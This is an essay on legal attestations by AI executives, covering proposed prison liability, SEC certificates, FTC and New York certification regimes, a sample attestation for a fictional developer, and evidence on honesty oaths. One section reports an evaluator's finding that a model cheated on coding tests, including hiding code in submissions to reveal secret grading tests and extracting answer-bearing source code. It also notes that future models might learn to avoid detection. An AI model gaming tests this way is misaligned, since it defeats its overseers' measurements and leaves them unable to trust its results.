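The executives signed a promise about what their companies would do. In an attestation, they would have stated that something was already true, for example that the auditor had started work and had seen every serious incident from the past six months. Someone who breaks a promise can say that circumstances changed, but that doesn't excuse a false statement of fact. The accord might still have some indirect legal force, because US consumer protection officials have treated broken public promises about privacy as deception and could try the same argument here.

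### Prison for harm

Other proposals would punish executives for what their AI systems do. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced one of these, the AI Agent Accountability Act, in the autumn of 2026 (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). It was still a proposal in early December.

Several AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had recently broken into other organisations' computers. MeriTalk reports that under the bill, someone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage could be liable under the main federal hacking law. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to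 develop AI responsibly "or face prison time" for the damage.

Under this bill, executives could go to prison if their companies' AI agents hack someone, even if they told regulators the truth. The bill would not punish executives for lying if their agents never hacked anyone. Britain's crime of causing a bank to fail also punishes the harm rather than false reporting. Laws of this kind can work against laws that require truthful reporting. If Penhale reports in May that its agent broke into a test network, prosecutors can use the report to show that Penhale knew about the danger before a real attack in August.

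As with American reports of weak controls, executives could conclude that it is safer to stay silent than to report a problem. Congress could reduce this risk by making it a separate offence to hide an incident, or by showing some leniency to companies that report early. But it would be hard to justify full protection for a company that reported a danger and then ignored it.

The FRONTIER Act also includes a prison sentence of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully violates an order to suspend a model, or directs someone else to violate it. The Commerce Secretary could give a developer such an order if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This penalty seems easier to apply fairly than the liability for hacking, because the executive would know exactly what the government had told her to stop.

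### Developers whose officers already certify

Some AI executives already sign personal certificates, because their companies have to file periodic reports with the SEC.

| Developer | US listing in early December 2026 | Do its officers certify reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | Listed for many years, Google through its parent Alphabet | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Yes, SpaceX's officers do |
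| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Yes, from its first periodic report |
| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential filing | Not yet |

The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company. This is true only if the term means a company that does little besides AI, since Google and Meta also train leading models. Some foreign developers are also listed in New York. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, files Form 20-F, so its officers certify once a year.

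SpaceX, which owns xAI, published its first quarterly report on 4 August, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The rules required the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify it. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Elon Musk as chief executive, and Fortune (2026) names Bret Johnsen as chief financial officer. Their certificates covered the $354 million set aside for litigation and anything the report said about AI.

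Anthropic (2026) filed its registration statement, Form S-1, on 26 October. The listing raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The first report Anthropic's officers certify will probably be the annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027, unless the company has to file a quarterly report before then. Newly listed companies don't have to publish management's section 404 assessment of internal control until their second annual report.

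Section 302 certificates do not cover Form S-1, but the law on that form is in some ways harsher. The chief executive, the finance chief, the chief accountant and most of the directors sign it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue each of them for a material misstatement without proving that the signer acted knowingly or recklessly. A signer's main defence, which the company does not have, is that she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

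The people who signed Anthropic's registration statement took on personal liability for what it told investors about AI risk. The prospectus, the main part of that statement, warns that advanced systems could produce outputs that "could be interpreted as coercive, deceptive, or manipulative", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports another warning, that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. When a company repeats such warnings in its annual report, the officers' certificates cover them too.

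Such warnings would mislead investors if the event had already happened, as with Calder's break-in. Cyprus Mail notes that Anthropic's own research has found code sabotage, help with fraud and manipulation of information in controlled tests. Publishing that research makes it harder to claim the company hid the problem. A developer that kept similar results private and warned only of what "could" happen would be in a weaker position.

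Suppose Penhale is also listed, and says in its annual report that outside experts test every major model before release. If the chief executive knows that Penhale skipped this testing for its latest model, and the omission would matter to investors, she can't truthfully sign the certification. Even if she doesn't know, she would still have to defend her conclusion about the disclosure controls.

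The materiality test limits how much safety information the certificates cover, because information is material only if it would matter to a reasonable shareholder. A skipped safety test matters to shareholders if it could lead to lawsuits, a lost customer or a delayed product. A small chance that the model helps somebody make a weapon matters a great deal to the public, but shareholders may not care about it unless it could cost the company money. The problem is worse in a large corporate group. A safety failure that would dominate the annual report of a company making only AI models might get just a footnote in SpaceX's, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells internet access.

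The certificates also do not cover the places where developers say the most about safety. Developers usually publish safety frameworks and test results on their websites. They may announce a serious incident in a blog post, or in a Form 8-K if it is important enough to investors.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but has postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to udn's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, which relays a Financial Times report. The SEC does not require signatures on a confidential draft. Until OpenAI files publicly, its executives can describe the safety of its models to investors, customers and regulators without signing a registration statement or an officer certificate.

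## Drafting a statement that an AI executive could truthfully sign

Suppose Congress required developers to apply for permission before training or releasing a powerful AI model, and Penhale's chief executive had to sign the application. She couldn't honestly sign a single statement that the application is accurate and the model is safe, because she can look up how much computing power Penhale used but can only guess what millions of strangers will do with the model. If she signed anyway and something went wrong, a prosecutor would struggle to prove what "safe" had meant.

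A drafter would do better to separate the claims by how far somebody else could check them.

| Kind of claim | Example | How an outsider could check it | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations" | Recalculate it from chip logs and bills | A wrong number, or one that leaves out computing the form asked for |
| Test result | "The model solved 12 of 80 virology problems" | Run the test again on the same version | A wrong score, a different version, or hidden conditions that changed the score |
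| Completeness | "We have withheld no adverse result" | Compare the results with a list of planned tests, and ask staff | One withheld result |
| Judgment | "We believe the risk is low" | Ask what the signers read and whom they consulted | The signers didn't believe it, or had no proper basis for it |
| Promise | "We will withdraw the model if it proves dangerous" | Wait | The signers never intended to do it |

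### Quantities

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, looks like the easiest claim to get right. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it like this:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. With a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, Penhale needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations for training. That is just below the 10²⁶ threshold in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The proposed law would regulate developers that cross the threshold and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

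Penhale then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and reward. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. The first figure was false only if the form asked about later training, as California's law does. The form therefore has to define what the figure covers before anyone can certify it.

An inspector can check the figure without trusting Penhale's formula. If 50,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ a second in total. The first stage of training should then take about 52 days. If electricity bills show that the chips were fully in use for 80 days, Penhale has to explain the extra 28 days, and reinforcement learning would account for only 12 of them.

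ARI applies a similar preference to its proposed reports on how much of a developer's research is now done by AI systems. It would base these reports on auditable measures, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Developers could add estimates of the researcher-hours that work replaced, but only as a supplement. The same rule would suit an attestation, because two honest people can disagree widely about researcher-hours.

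### Test results

A test score is also a number, but it depends on choices that the score doesn't show. The testers decide which version of the model to test, whether to leave its safeguards on, how many attempts to allow and how to score odd behaviour.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into the last of these problems in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

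The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

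| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

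Suppose Penhale had these results, and the law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 100 hours. Its chief executive could follow the evaluator's usual method and sign a statement that the horizon was 11.3 hours. But a regulator who read only that figure would not know that another scoring rule gave a horizon more than 20 times as long. If the regulator chose a scoring rule in advance, developers couldn't pick the most convenient one, but the measurement would still be unreliable. A truthful statement would give all three figures, explain the scoring, and say that the evaluator trusted none of them.

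METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That may well be right, but it is an opinion drawn from several kinds of evidence, so an attestation should list it as a judgment.

Good results need just as much explanation. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. "We observed no deception" could be true of a very deceptive model, so the signer should also have to state how Penhale looked for deception.

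### Withheld results

A statement that Penhale has withheld no adverse result is false if one engineer forgot to report one. At a company that runs thousands of tests a week, no executive can rule that out. It is also unclear what counts as adverse. A test that crashed halfway through while the model was doing something alarming might be a bad result or just a broken test.

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial. Penhale could likewise register each planned safety test and sign a statement that its application reports the outcome of every registered test, including those it abandoned. Somebody could still run an unregistered test and hide it, so the signers should also state whom they asked about other results.

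An annual audit might not fill this gap. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, under which a developer would write its own safety report and decide what to redact. An auditor would test whether the developer followed its own safety framework, but not whether the report left anything out. Khan recommends a fixed list of contents, an official to settle disputes over redactions, and a confidential, unredacted copy for the regulator.

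Khan also points out that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although several of the duties it proposed depend on the term. Definitions can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later the government had not settled which incidents companies must report. A signer can't swear that she has disclosed every "adverse" result until someone has defined "adverse".

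The public also needs to know whether a developer could have suppressed an outsider's findings. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood that these teams were checking only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If Penhale cites an outside evaluator, it should disclose any right it had to block the evaluator's conclusions.

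### Judgments and promises

The best American guide to signed opinions is a case about Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. Omnicare wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under section 11 of the Securities Act, without claiming that Omnicare had lied about its belief.

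The Supreme Court (2015) held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. Investors can still sue over an opinion, however, and the Court's reasoning would apply to Penhale's sentence "We believe the risk is low" as follows:

- The sentence is false if the signers thought the risk was high. They would have misstated their own belief.
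- If they add "because outside biologists tested this version", they have put a fact inside the opinion. That fact is false if the biologists tested an earlier version.
- The sentence can mislead if the signers leave out how little they did to form the opinion. The Court's example was a company that called its conduct lawful without asking a lawyer. Penhale would be in a similar position if nobody had tested the model's knowledge of biology, or if its own safety team had advised against release.

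A precise statement of belief implies more investigation than a vague one. The Court observed that someone who believes she has "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" seems to have investigated more than someone who believes she has enough stock. Similarly, "We believe the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000" implies that somebody has calculated it. If nobody has, a vaguer sentence is more honest.

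Omnicare objected that any inquiry into the basis for an opinion would be "hopelessly amorphous" and would lead companies to publish fewer opinions. The Court replied that this was a policy argument for Congress. The objection matters here because a developer that must give an opinion can still make it so bland that the regulator learns nothing from it. The form could prevent this by requiring a view on particular dangers, with the main evidence on each side.

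In *Omnicare*, the Court interpreted one section of a securities law, so its test would not automatically govern an AI application. The Court noted that ordinary misrepresentation law contains similar principles, especially for a speaker with special knowledge that the listener lacks. An AI developer and its regulator fit that description fairly well, but writing the test into the new law would be safer.

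Promises are poorly suited to an attestation, because breaking one later doesn't make the original statement false. The regulator could instead make withdrawing a dangerous model a condition of the permit, so that Penhale's original intentions wouldn't matter. The chief executive can attest to a fact that makes the promise more credible, such as that engineers completed a practice withdrawal in 40 minutes on 12 May.

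### Facebook's privacy certificates

Mark Zuckerberg already has to sign a similar statement about privacy. In July 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for breaking an earlier settlement (NPR, 2019). The order the FTC (2019) filed in court requires Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers to sign a certificate each quarter.

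They certify on the company's behalf that its privacy program complies with the order in all material respects. They also certify that the company is not aware of any material non-compliance that it has neither corrected nor disclosed to the FTC. Once a year they sign a similar certificate about the whole order. The FTC's majority (2019) wrote that false certificates would expose the signers to civil and criminal penalties.

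The order also entitles Zuckerberg to rely "solely" on his own knowledge, sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff, summaries of the company's privacy reviews, and material issues from its incident reports. James Kohm, the FTC's head of enforcement, told NPR that there was "no ostrich defense", and he was right that Zuckerberg can't refuse to read the summaries. But if staff soften a warning before it reaches a summary, as they did with Calder's hotel fee, Zuckerberg could sign a false certificate in good faith.

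An independent assessor also examines the privacy program every two years. The assessor can't rely mainly on attestations by Facebook's management, so Zuckerberg's signature isn't enough to prove that his certification is true.

The results are hard to judge. The assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reviewed the six months to April 2021 and found the foundations of an effective program in place, along with gaps and weaknesses that needed substantial further work. The FTC's May 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had failed to run an effective program and had misled users. It proposed to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program fully complied. Meta's head of communications called this a "political stunt", according to JD Supra (2023).

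None of this tests the certificates. Under the order's timetable, the first one should have covered July to September 2021, after the period Protiviti examined. The FTC also alleged misstatements to users, but those had ended by June 2020. The public version of the FTC's 2023 document contains no charge over a certificate. Meta and the FTC have also disputed who has authority over the settlement. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports Meta's argument that a federal court has exclusive jurisdiction.

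### New York's admission of non-compliance

The New York Department of Financial Services has required the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to certify their cybersecurity every year since 2018. At first the rule provided only for a certificate of compliance, so a firm that had not finished its security work could either file a false certificate or file nothing.

Since 2024, firms have had a third option. By 15 April each year, a firm must either certify that it materially complied with the rule during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. In an acknowledgment, it must identify each section it failed to comply with, describe the failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it already has. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must sign either document. A firm that certifies compliance needs records that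 demonstrate it and must keep them for five years.

The department has punished false certificates. In 2021 National Securities Corporation, a brokerage, paid $3 million in a settlement that covered a false certificate for 2019, when it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication. Robinhood's cryptocurrency business paid $30 million in 2022 over weak money-laundering and security controls, and the department also found that the business should not have certified compliance. The companies paid these penalties, not the people who signed. Both cases came before the acknowledgment existed. No published study appears to show whether firms have become more candid or more secure since it was introduced.

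Even so, the acknowledgment is a good idea for AI. If Penhale has finished nine of ten required tests, its chief executive can admit that one is missing, and the regulator can decide whether to wait. Companies will admit such gaps only if doing so harms them less than a concealed failure would. American companies that reported weak financial controls before a restatement fared slightly worse than those that had kept quiet, so the regulator would need to treat admission visibly more leniently than concealment.

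### Who signs, and what they must check

The argument for having the chief executive sign is that she controls the budget and the launch date, so she can give the safety team another month if they need it. But she may not understand the tests, and would mostly be certifying other people's work. The head of safety understands the tests better, but he often can't delay a launch, and a company could appoint somebody pliable or blame him afterwards.

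Facebook's order and New York's rule both require two signatures, which seems right for AI too. But each signer might assume the other has checked. Penhale could reduce that risk by having the head of safety alone sign for the test results and both signers sign for the judgment. ARI's blueprint takes a more British approach, in which each developer would name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. That officer could also be the second signer.

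Drafters must also decide how much the signers have to do before signing. The words "to my knowledge", as in the American certificates, would protect an honest executive but could also give her a reason not to ask questions. If she has to sign "after reasonable inquiry", ignorance is a weaker excuse, but she can't be sure how much inquiry a judge will later consider reasonable in a field with few settled practices.

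Signers can solve much of this by listing in the statement the documents they read and the people they questioned. A regulator could then see at once if they had skipped something important. Facebook's order contains such a list but lets signers rely only on what is in it. For AI, the list should be a minimum, so that a chief executive who hears a rumour about a bad test has to follow it up. A careless inquiry could lead to a civil fine, with prison only for signers who knew the statement was false.

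### When to sign, and when to correct

Before training, Penhale's chief executive can truthfully describe the planned computing power, the data centre's security and the conditions for stopping, but she doesn't know what the model will be able to do. A law that made her certify its abilities then would face the strongest objection made to California's SB 1047.

By the time of public release, the executive has test results, but employees may have been using the model for months. ARI counts internal use as deployment for this reason. The executive should therefore sign a short statement of plans before training, a full attestation before the first substantial internal use, and an update before release. Each should give a cut-off time and identify the exact version, because developers keep changing their models. For example, METR tested both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one it called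 "railfree", and a result for one may not hold for the other.

Regular statements also catch gradual changes, though signers may come to treat them as routine. Facebook's executives have up to 45 days after each quarter to certify. ARI would require developers to report quarterly on the automation of AI research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change.

Without a duty to correct, a statement that was true when signed could become false and mislead the regulator for years. The duty should cover only errors that could change a decision about the model, because a duty to correct every small error would overwhelm officials with trivial corrections. ARI would protect developers that find and correct their own filing errors in good faith, and would never penalise a developer solely for a truthful disclosure. That protection needs a limit, because a developer might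 otherwise file carelessly and correct only the mistakes that somebody was about to expose. A developer could lose the protection if it waited to correct an error until the regulator or a journalist asked about it.

### Sub-certificates and dissent

Sub-certificates help because the people who ran the tests know things their bosses don't. But collecting dozens of them can also let a chief executive shift blame to the people who signed. Penhale should ask for only a few, from the people who led each registered test, and attach them in full. The lead author of the biology tests would state which version the biologists used, instead of certifying that "all evaluations were satisfactory".

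Some of those people may disagree with the conclusion. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court considered a hypothetical company whose six senior lawyers approved a practice while one junior lawyer doubted it. The Court said that omitting the doubt would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer proved right. Under that test alone, Penhale would not have to disclose that a lone researcher thought the model too dangerous to release.

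This seems reasonable for investors, who mostly want the company's considered view. A safety regulator has more use for the minority opinion, because a junior dissenter may be the only person who looked at the raw data. Letting staff record a dissent also gives them an option short of resigning or going to the press.

The argument against allowing dissents is that people might dissent to protect themselves, or argue less openly in meetings if their doubts could end up in a government file. Limiting the right to people who led a test, ran a safety team or reviewed the release would reduce the number of dissents. The company should attach their words unedited, and the regulator should keep them confidential. As a related safeguard, Facebook's order requires the company to keep any document that contradicts or calls into question its compliance.

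### Who receives the statement

The SEC has the most experience with signed statements, but its job is to protect investors. The FTC can act against deceptive companies but has less expertise in biology or computer security. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and would understand the annexes, but under OpenAI's proposal it could only evaluate models and recommend safeguards, not block a release.

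The best recipient for the attestation is probably a technical agency that can demand documents, refuse permission and refer suspected lies to the Justice Department. The public could have a shorter version. Whichever agency it chose, Congress would need to specify who enforces the attestation and in which court. Otherwise, a developer could spend years disputing those points, as Meta is doing with the FTC.

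### The "Sarbanes-Oxley for AI" proposal

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a preprint of February 2026, argues that AI companies today resemble public companies before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, because they know far more than outsiders, profit from favourable reports, and write those reports without independent checks or personal liability. It proposes personal certification as well as independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls, all modelled on the Act. It also proposes two rules with no counterpart in finance: companies would have to disclose features that make an AI system seem human, and they could not escape accountability by treating the system as a legal person.

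The comparison is fair on the main point, since no AI law makes an executive certify a safety report. But accounting already had shared rules in 2002, and AI evaluation does not. If Calder's finance chief and its auditor disagreed about loan losses, they could both argue from those rules. An AI auditor would have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model's time horizon was 11 hours or 270. Congress could now require executives to sign statements about quantities and test conditions, but audits of what a model can do will mean little until evaluators agree on how to measure it.

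Accurate reporting would not prevent many of the harms that the preprint describes, such as suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. A developer could describe its tests truthfully and still sell a chatbot that harms vulnerable people. Rules on product design or lawsuits over defective products would address that problem more directly.

The two extra rules are weaker still. A human name and a warm voice make a chatbot seem human, but so does the word "I", and a signer could never be sure that she had listed every such feature. A ban on legal personhood for AI would do no harm, but companies can't yet use personhood to escape liability anyway. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's bad advice and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

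### A model attestation

The attestation below is the author's illustration. Penhale, its model Harrier 2 and all the figures are fictional, and no law prescribes this wording.

| Clause | Who signs | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Version.** "This statement is about Harrier 2, version 2.0.7, as it stood at 6 p.m. on 1 June." | Both | Penhale releases a different version under this statement |
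| **2. Compute.** "Training this version took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. Annex A contains the calculation and chip logs." | Both | A materially wrong total, or a missing stage of training |
| **3. Tests.** "Annex B reports every test in our safety register for this version, including those we abandoned. It gives the version tested, the conditions, the scoring rule, and the result under any other rule we tried." | Head of safety | A missing entry, a wrong score or an unmentioned scoring rule |
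| **4. Other results.** "I asked all nine test leaders whether they knew of any other result that suggested a greater danger. Annex C contains their signed answers in full." | Head of safety | He left somebody out or edited an answer |
| **5. Outside evaluators.** "Annex D describes the access we gave each evaluator and any right we had to change, delay or block their findings." | Both | An undisclosed limit or right |
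| **6. Judgment.** "We have read Annexes A to F. We believe that this version is unlikely to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Tests 4, 7 and 12 support this view, and test 9 points the other way." | Both | They had not read the annexes, did not hold the belief, or left out something that undermined its basis |
| **7. Dissent.** "Two people have recorded a dissent, which is in Annex E in their own words. I have not asked anyone to change or withdraw a result or a dissent." | Each separately | A missing dissent, or pressure from the signer |
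| **8. Exceptions.** "Our safety framework requires a second outside cyber test, which we have not finished. Annex F explains why and gives a completion date of 20 June." | Chief executive | Another material failure that she knew about or would have found by reasonable inquiry |
| **9. Correction.** "We accept a duty to report any material error in this statement within four business days of learning of it." | Both | This is a duty, so the regulator would penalise a breach of it separately |

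This form would probably have exposed Penhale's mistake about the biologists. To complete clause 3, somebody would have had to write down which version the biologists tested, and the version number would not have matched the one in clause 1. The chief executive could have noticed the mismatch without understanding any biology.

Clause 6 would be the hardest to enforce. If Harrier 2 later helped someone make a weapon, the two signers could answer that they had sincerely thought this unlikely, and that answer might succeed under the *Omnicare* test. But they would have told the regulator before release that the result of test 9 was evidence against their view, and officials could have asked about it while they could still refuse permission.

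## Would a signed statement deter an AI developer from misstating?

Penhale's executives could complete every clause of that form and still lie. Suppose test 9 went so badly that reporting it would delay Harrier 2 by three months while a rival launches. The chief executive and the head of safety could agree to leave it out. Their choice would depend partly on their consciences and partly on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

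### Detection, proof and loss

An executive who thinks only of her own interests has a reason to tell the truth if:

chance of detection × chance of proof × personal loss > personal gain from lying

Detection means someone outside the deception finds out the statement was false. Proof means the authorities can then show, to the required standard, that she was at fault. Her loss includes fines, cancelled shares, a ruined career and prison, weighted by how much she fears it. Her gain is what a false statement would bring her beyond what a truthful one would, so it is larger if honesty gets people into trouble, as it did for the American companies that reported weak controls.

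Suppose an executive would lose $100 million if the authorities proved she was at fault for a false statement, and the chance of detection is 33%, the best estimate for fraud at large American companies before 2002. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI developers, and the other numbers here are illustrative. If the authorities could prove her fault in 5% of detected cases, the expected cost of lying would be 0.33 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $1.65 million.

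| | Chance of detection | Chance of proof | Expected cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signature, no audits | 33% | 5% | $1.65 million |
| Signature only | 33% | 15% | $4.95 million |
| Audits only | 80% | 5% | $4 million |
| Signature and audits | 80% | 15% | $12 million |

The signature triples the expected penalty for lying and the audits multiply it by about 2.4, so together they multiply it by more than seven. Without audits, people would detect 33 of every 100 lies, and the signature would let the authorities prove about three more of those cases. With audits, people would detect 80, and the signature would let the authorities prove eight more. The signature can lead to a penalty only if someone detects the lie, and when an audit exposes one, the authorities still have to establish who knew about it.

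The assumption that a signed statement triples the chance of proof is generous for a crime that requires knowledge. Scrushy's case depended on what he knew, and his certificates did not help establish that. The assumption is more realistic for a form on which signers list what they read and whom they asked.

The effect of signatures and audits depends on how much the executive stands to gain from lying. For $1 million, she wouldn't lie even without either measure. For $3 million, either one would deter her, and for $10 million it would take both. For $50 million, she would lie even with both in place. To deter her then, the authorities would need, for example, an 80% chance of detecting the lie and a chance of proof above 62.5%, which is a lot to expect in a dispute about her state of mind.

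The table also treats the chances of detection and proof as independent, but they probably aren't, since auditors keep records that help with both. A signature could raise the chance of detection if it led the chief executive to collect statements from staff and one of them mentioned test 9, or lower it if it frightened everyone into secrecy. If secrecy cut detection from 33% to 11%, the expected cost with a signature would fall back to $1.65 million, and the signature would add no deterrence.

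An executive is deterred by the chance of punishment she perceives, which may differ from the actual chance. People who commit fraud presumably expect to get away with it. People can also overestimate the risk. British and Australian managers reported becoming more careful under regimes that punished hardly anyone.

Carelessness is much easier to deter than lying. Suppose Penhale's chief executive hasn't asked which version of the model the outside biologists tested. There is a 2% chance that the statement about their tests is wrong, and a civil penalty for signing without reasonable inquiry would cost her $5 million. With a 33% chance of detection and a 15% chance of proof after that, not asking has an expected cost of about $5,000. Asking takes ten minutes, so even a busy executive should do it. A signature could therefore deter a fair amount of carelessness, but only if the law punishes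 careless signing, and it would do little to stop a determined liar.

### Does the act of signing make people more honest?

A signature might also affect people's consciences, even if nobody checks what they wrote, but the best-known evidence for this has been discredited.

In 2012 five researchers reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance customers. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, a difference of 10%. Drivers often have a reason to understate their mileage, so the higher figures looked more honest. Moving a signature box costs almost nothing, and governments around the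 world tried it.

Eight years later, the same five people helped to overturn it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six experiments with 5,794 people, none of which showed a benefit from signing first. One experiment repeated an original laboratory study with 1,235 people instead of 101. In the original, signing first reduced the performance people claimed by about one standard deviation, a large effect for such a small change. In the repeat, it made almost no difference.

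Kristal and colleagues also noticed that, before the experiment began, the customers in the insurance data who would sign at the bottom had driven about 15,000 more miles, on average, than those who would sign at the top. With thousands of customers in each group, random assignment should have made the averages nearly equal.

In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published research, reported that the data looked strange because someone had fabricated them. In the file, as many people had driven 40,000 miles as had driven 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Customers often round the mileage they report, but the new readings showed no sign of rounding. A spreadsheet's random number function would produce this pattern. The bloggers could not tell from the file who was responsible.

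The journal withdrew the paper in September with *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021). The notice cited the bloggers' evidence, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. In Data Colada's *Clusterfake*, the bloggers later questioned the data from one of the paper's laboratory experiments.

These findings settle less than they might seem to, because the dispute was about where to sign. Kristal and colleagues stressed that they were not testing whether signing is better than not signing. One of their experiments did include people who signed nothing, and those people exaggerated their dice rolls about as much as the people who signed, but that is weak evidence that signing makes no difference.

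Janis Zickfeld, a social psychologist at Aarhus University in Denmark, led a much larger experiment on whether people are more honest after taking an oath than without one. Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* describes how his team recruited 21,506 people in the United States and Britain to play an online tax game. Players earned money from a sorting task, reported their earnings, and gave 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross. They could lie without penalty. A control group of 953 took no oath, and the others each took one of 21 oaths.

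People who took an oath declared 86.2% of their income on average, compared with 82.3% in the control group. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect, ranging from 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath cut the share of people who lied from 31.3% to 18.5%, and the share of tax lost from 22% to 11.6%. Because it was the best of 21, its result is probably partly due to luck, and a repeat might find a smaller effect.

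In the most effective oath, people promised honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" rather than just "in this study". Stating that misreporting was forbidden also helped. Appeals to trust between citizens, or to being an honest person, had no significant effect. Retyping the oath instead of ticking a box strengthened some of the oaths that already worked.

In Zickfeld's experiment, people were more honest when they took the oath just before reporting their income than when they took it before starting the task. Both oaths came before the report, so this result doesn't support the 2012 claim, which Kristal and colleagues tested by comparing signatures before and after the report.

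*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* describes seven smaller online studies in Britain, Mexico and the United States, whose researchers registered their plans in advance. Signing an honesty oath reduced cheating in these studies too, but feeling committed to another participant made no difference.

### From a tax game to a safety filing

Versions of this tax game have existed for more than four decades, and *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* notes that behaviour in it matches real tax compliance well. But the comparison is with individuals reporting their own income, and Penhale's chief executive would be signing a document that dozens of people wrote, about tests she didn't run.

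The players also knew exactly what they had earned, so everyone who gave a false figure either lied or made a mistake. An executive usually has only a vague suspicion. If she has heard that test 9 "had some issues", she can convince herself that signing isn't lying, and an oath then has little effect.

The sums at stake were also small. The whole group's dishonesty cost the Red Cross about $930, or 14% of the tax due, which implies that the average player owed around 30 cents. In the earlier arithmetic, an oath adds a deterrent that works even if nobody finds out about the lie, the discomfort of breaking one's word. For roughly one person in eight, the best oath made that discomfort outweigh a gain of some cents, but nobody knows how it would compare with $10 million.

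Players also took the oath only once, but an executive might sign the same words every quarter for ten years, advised by a lawyer who treats them as a liability to manage. The experiment can't show whether the effect would last under those conditions.

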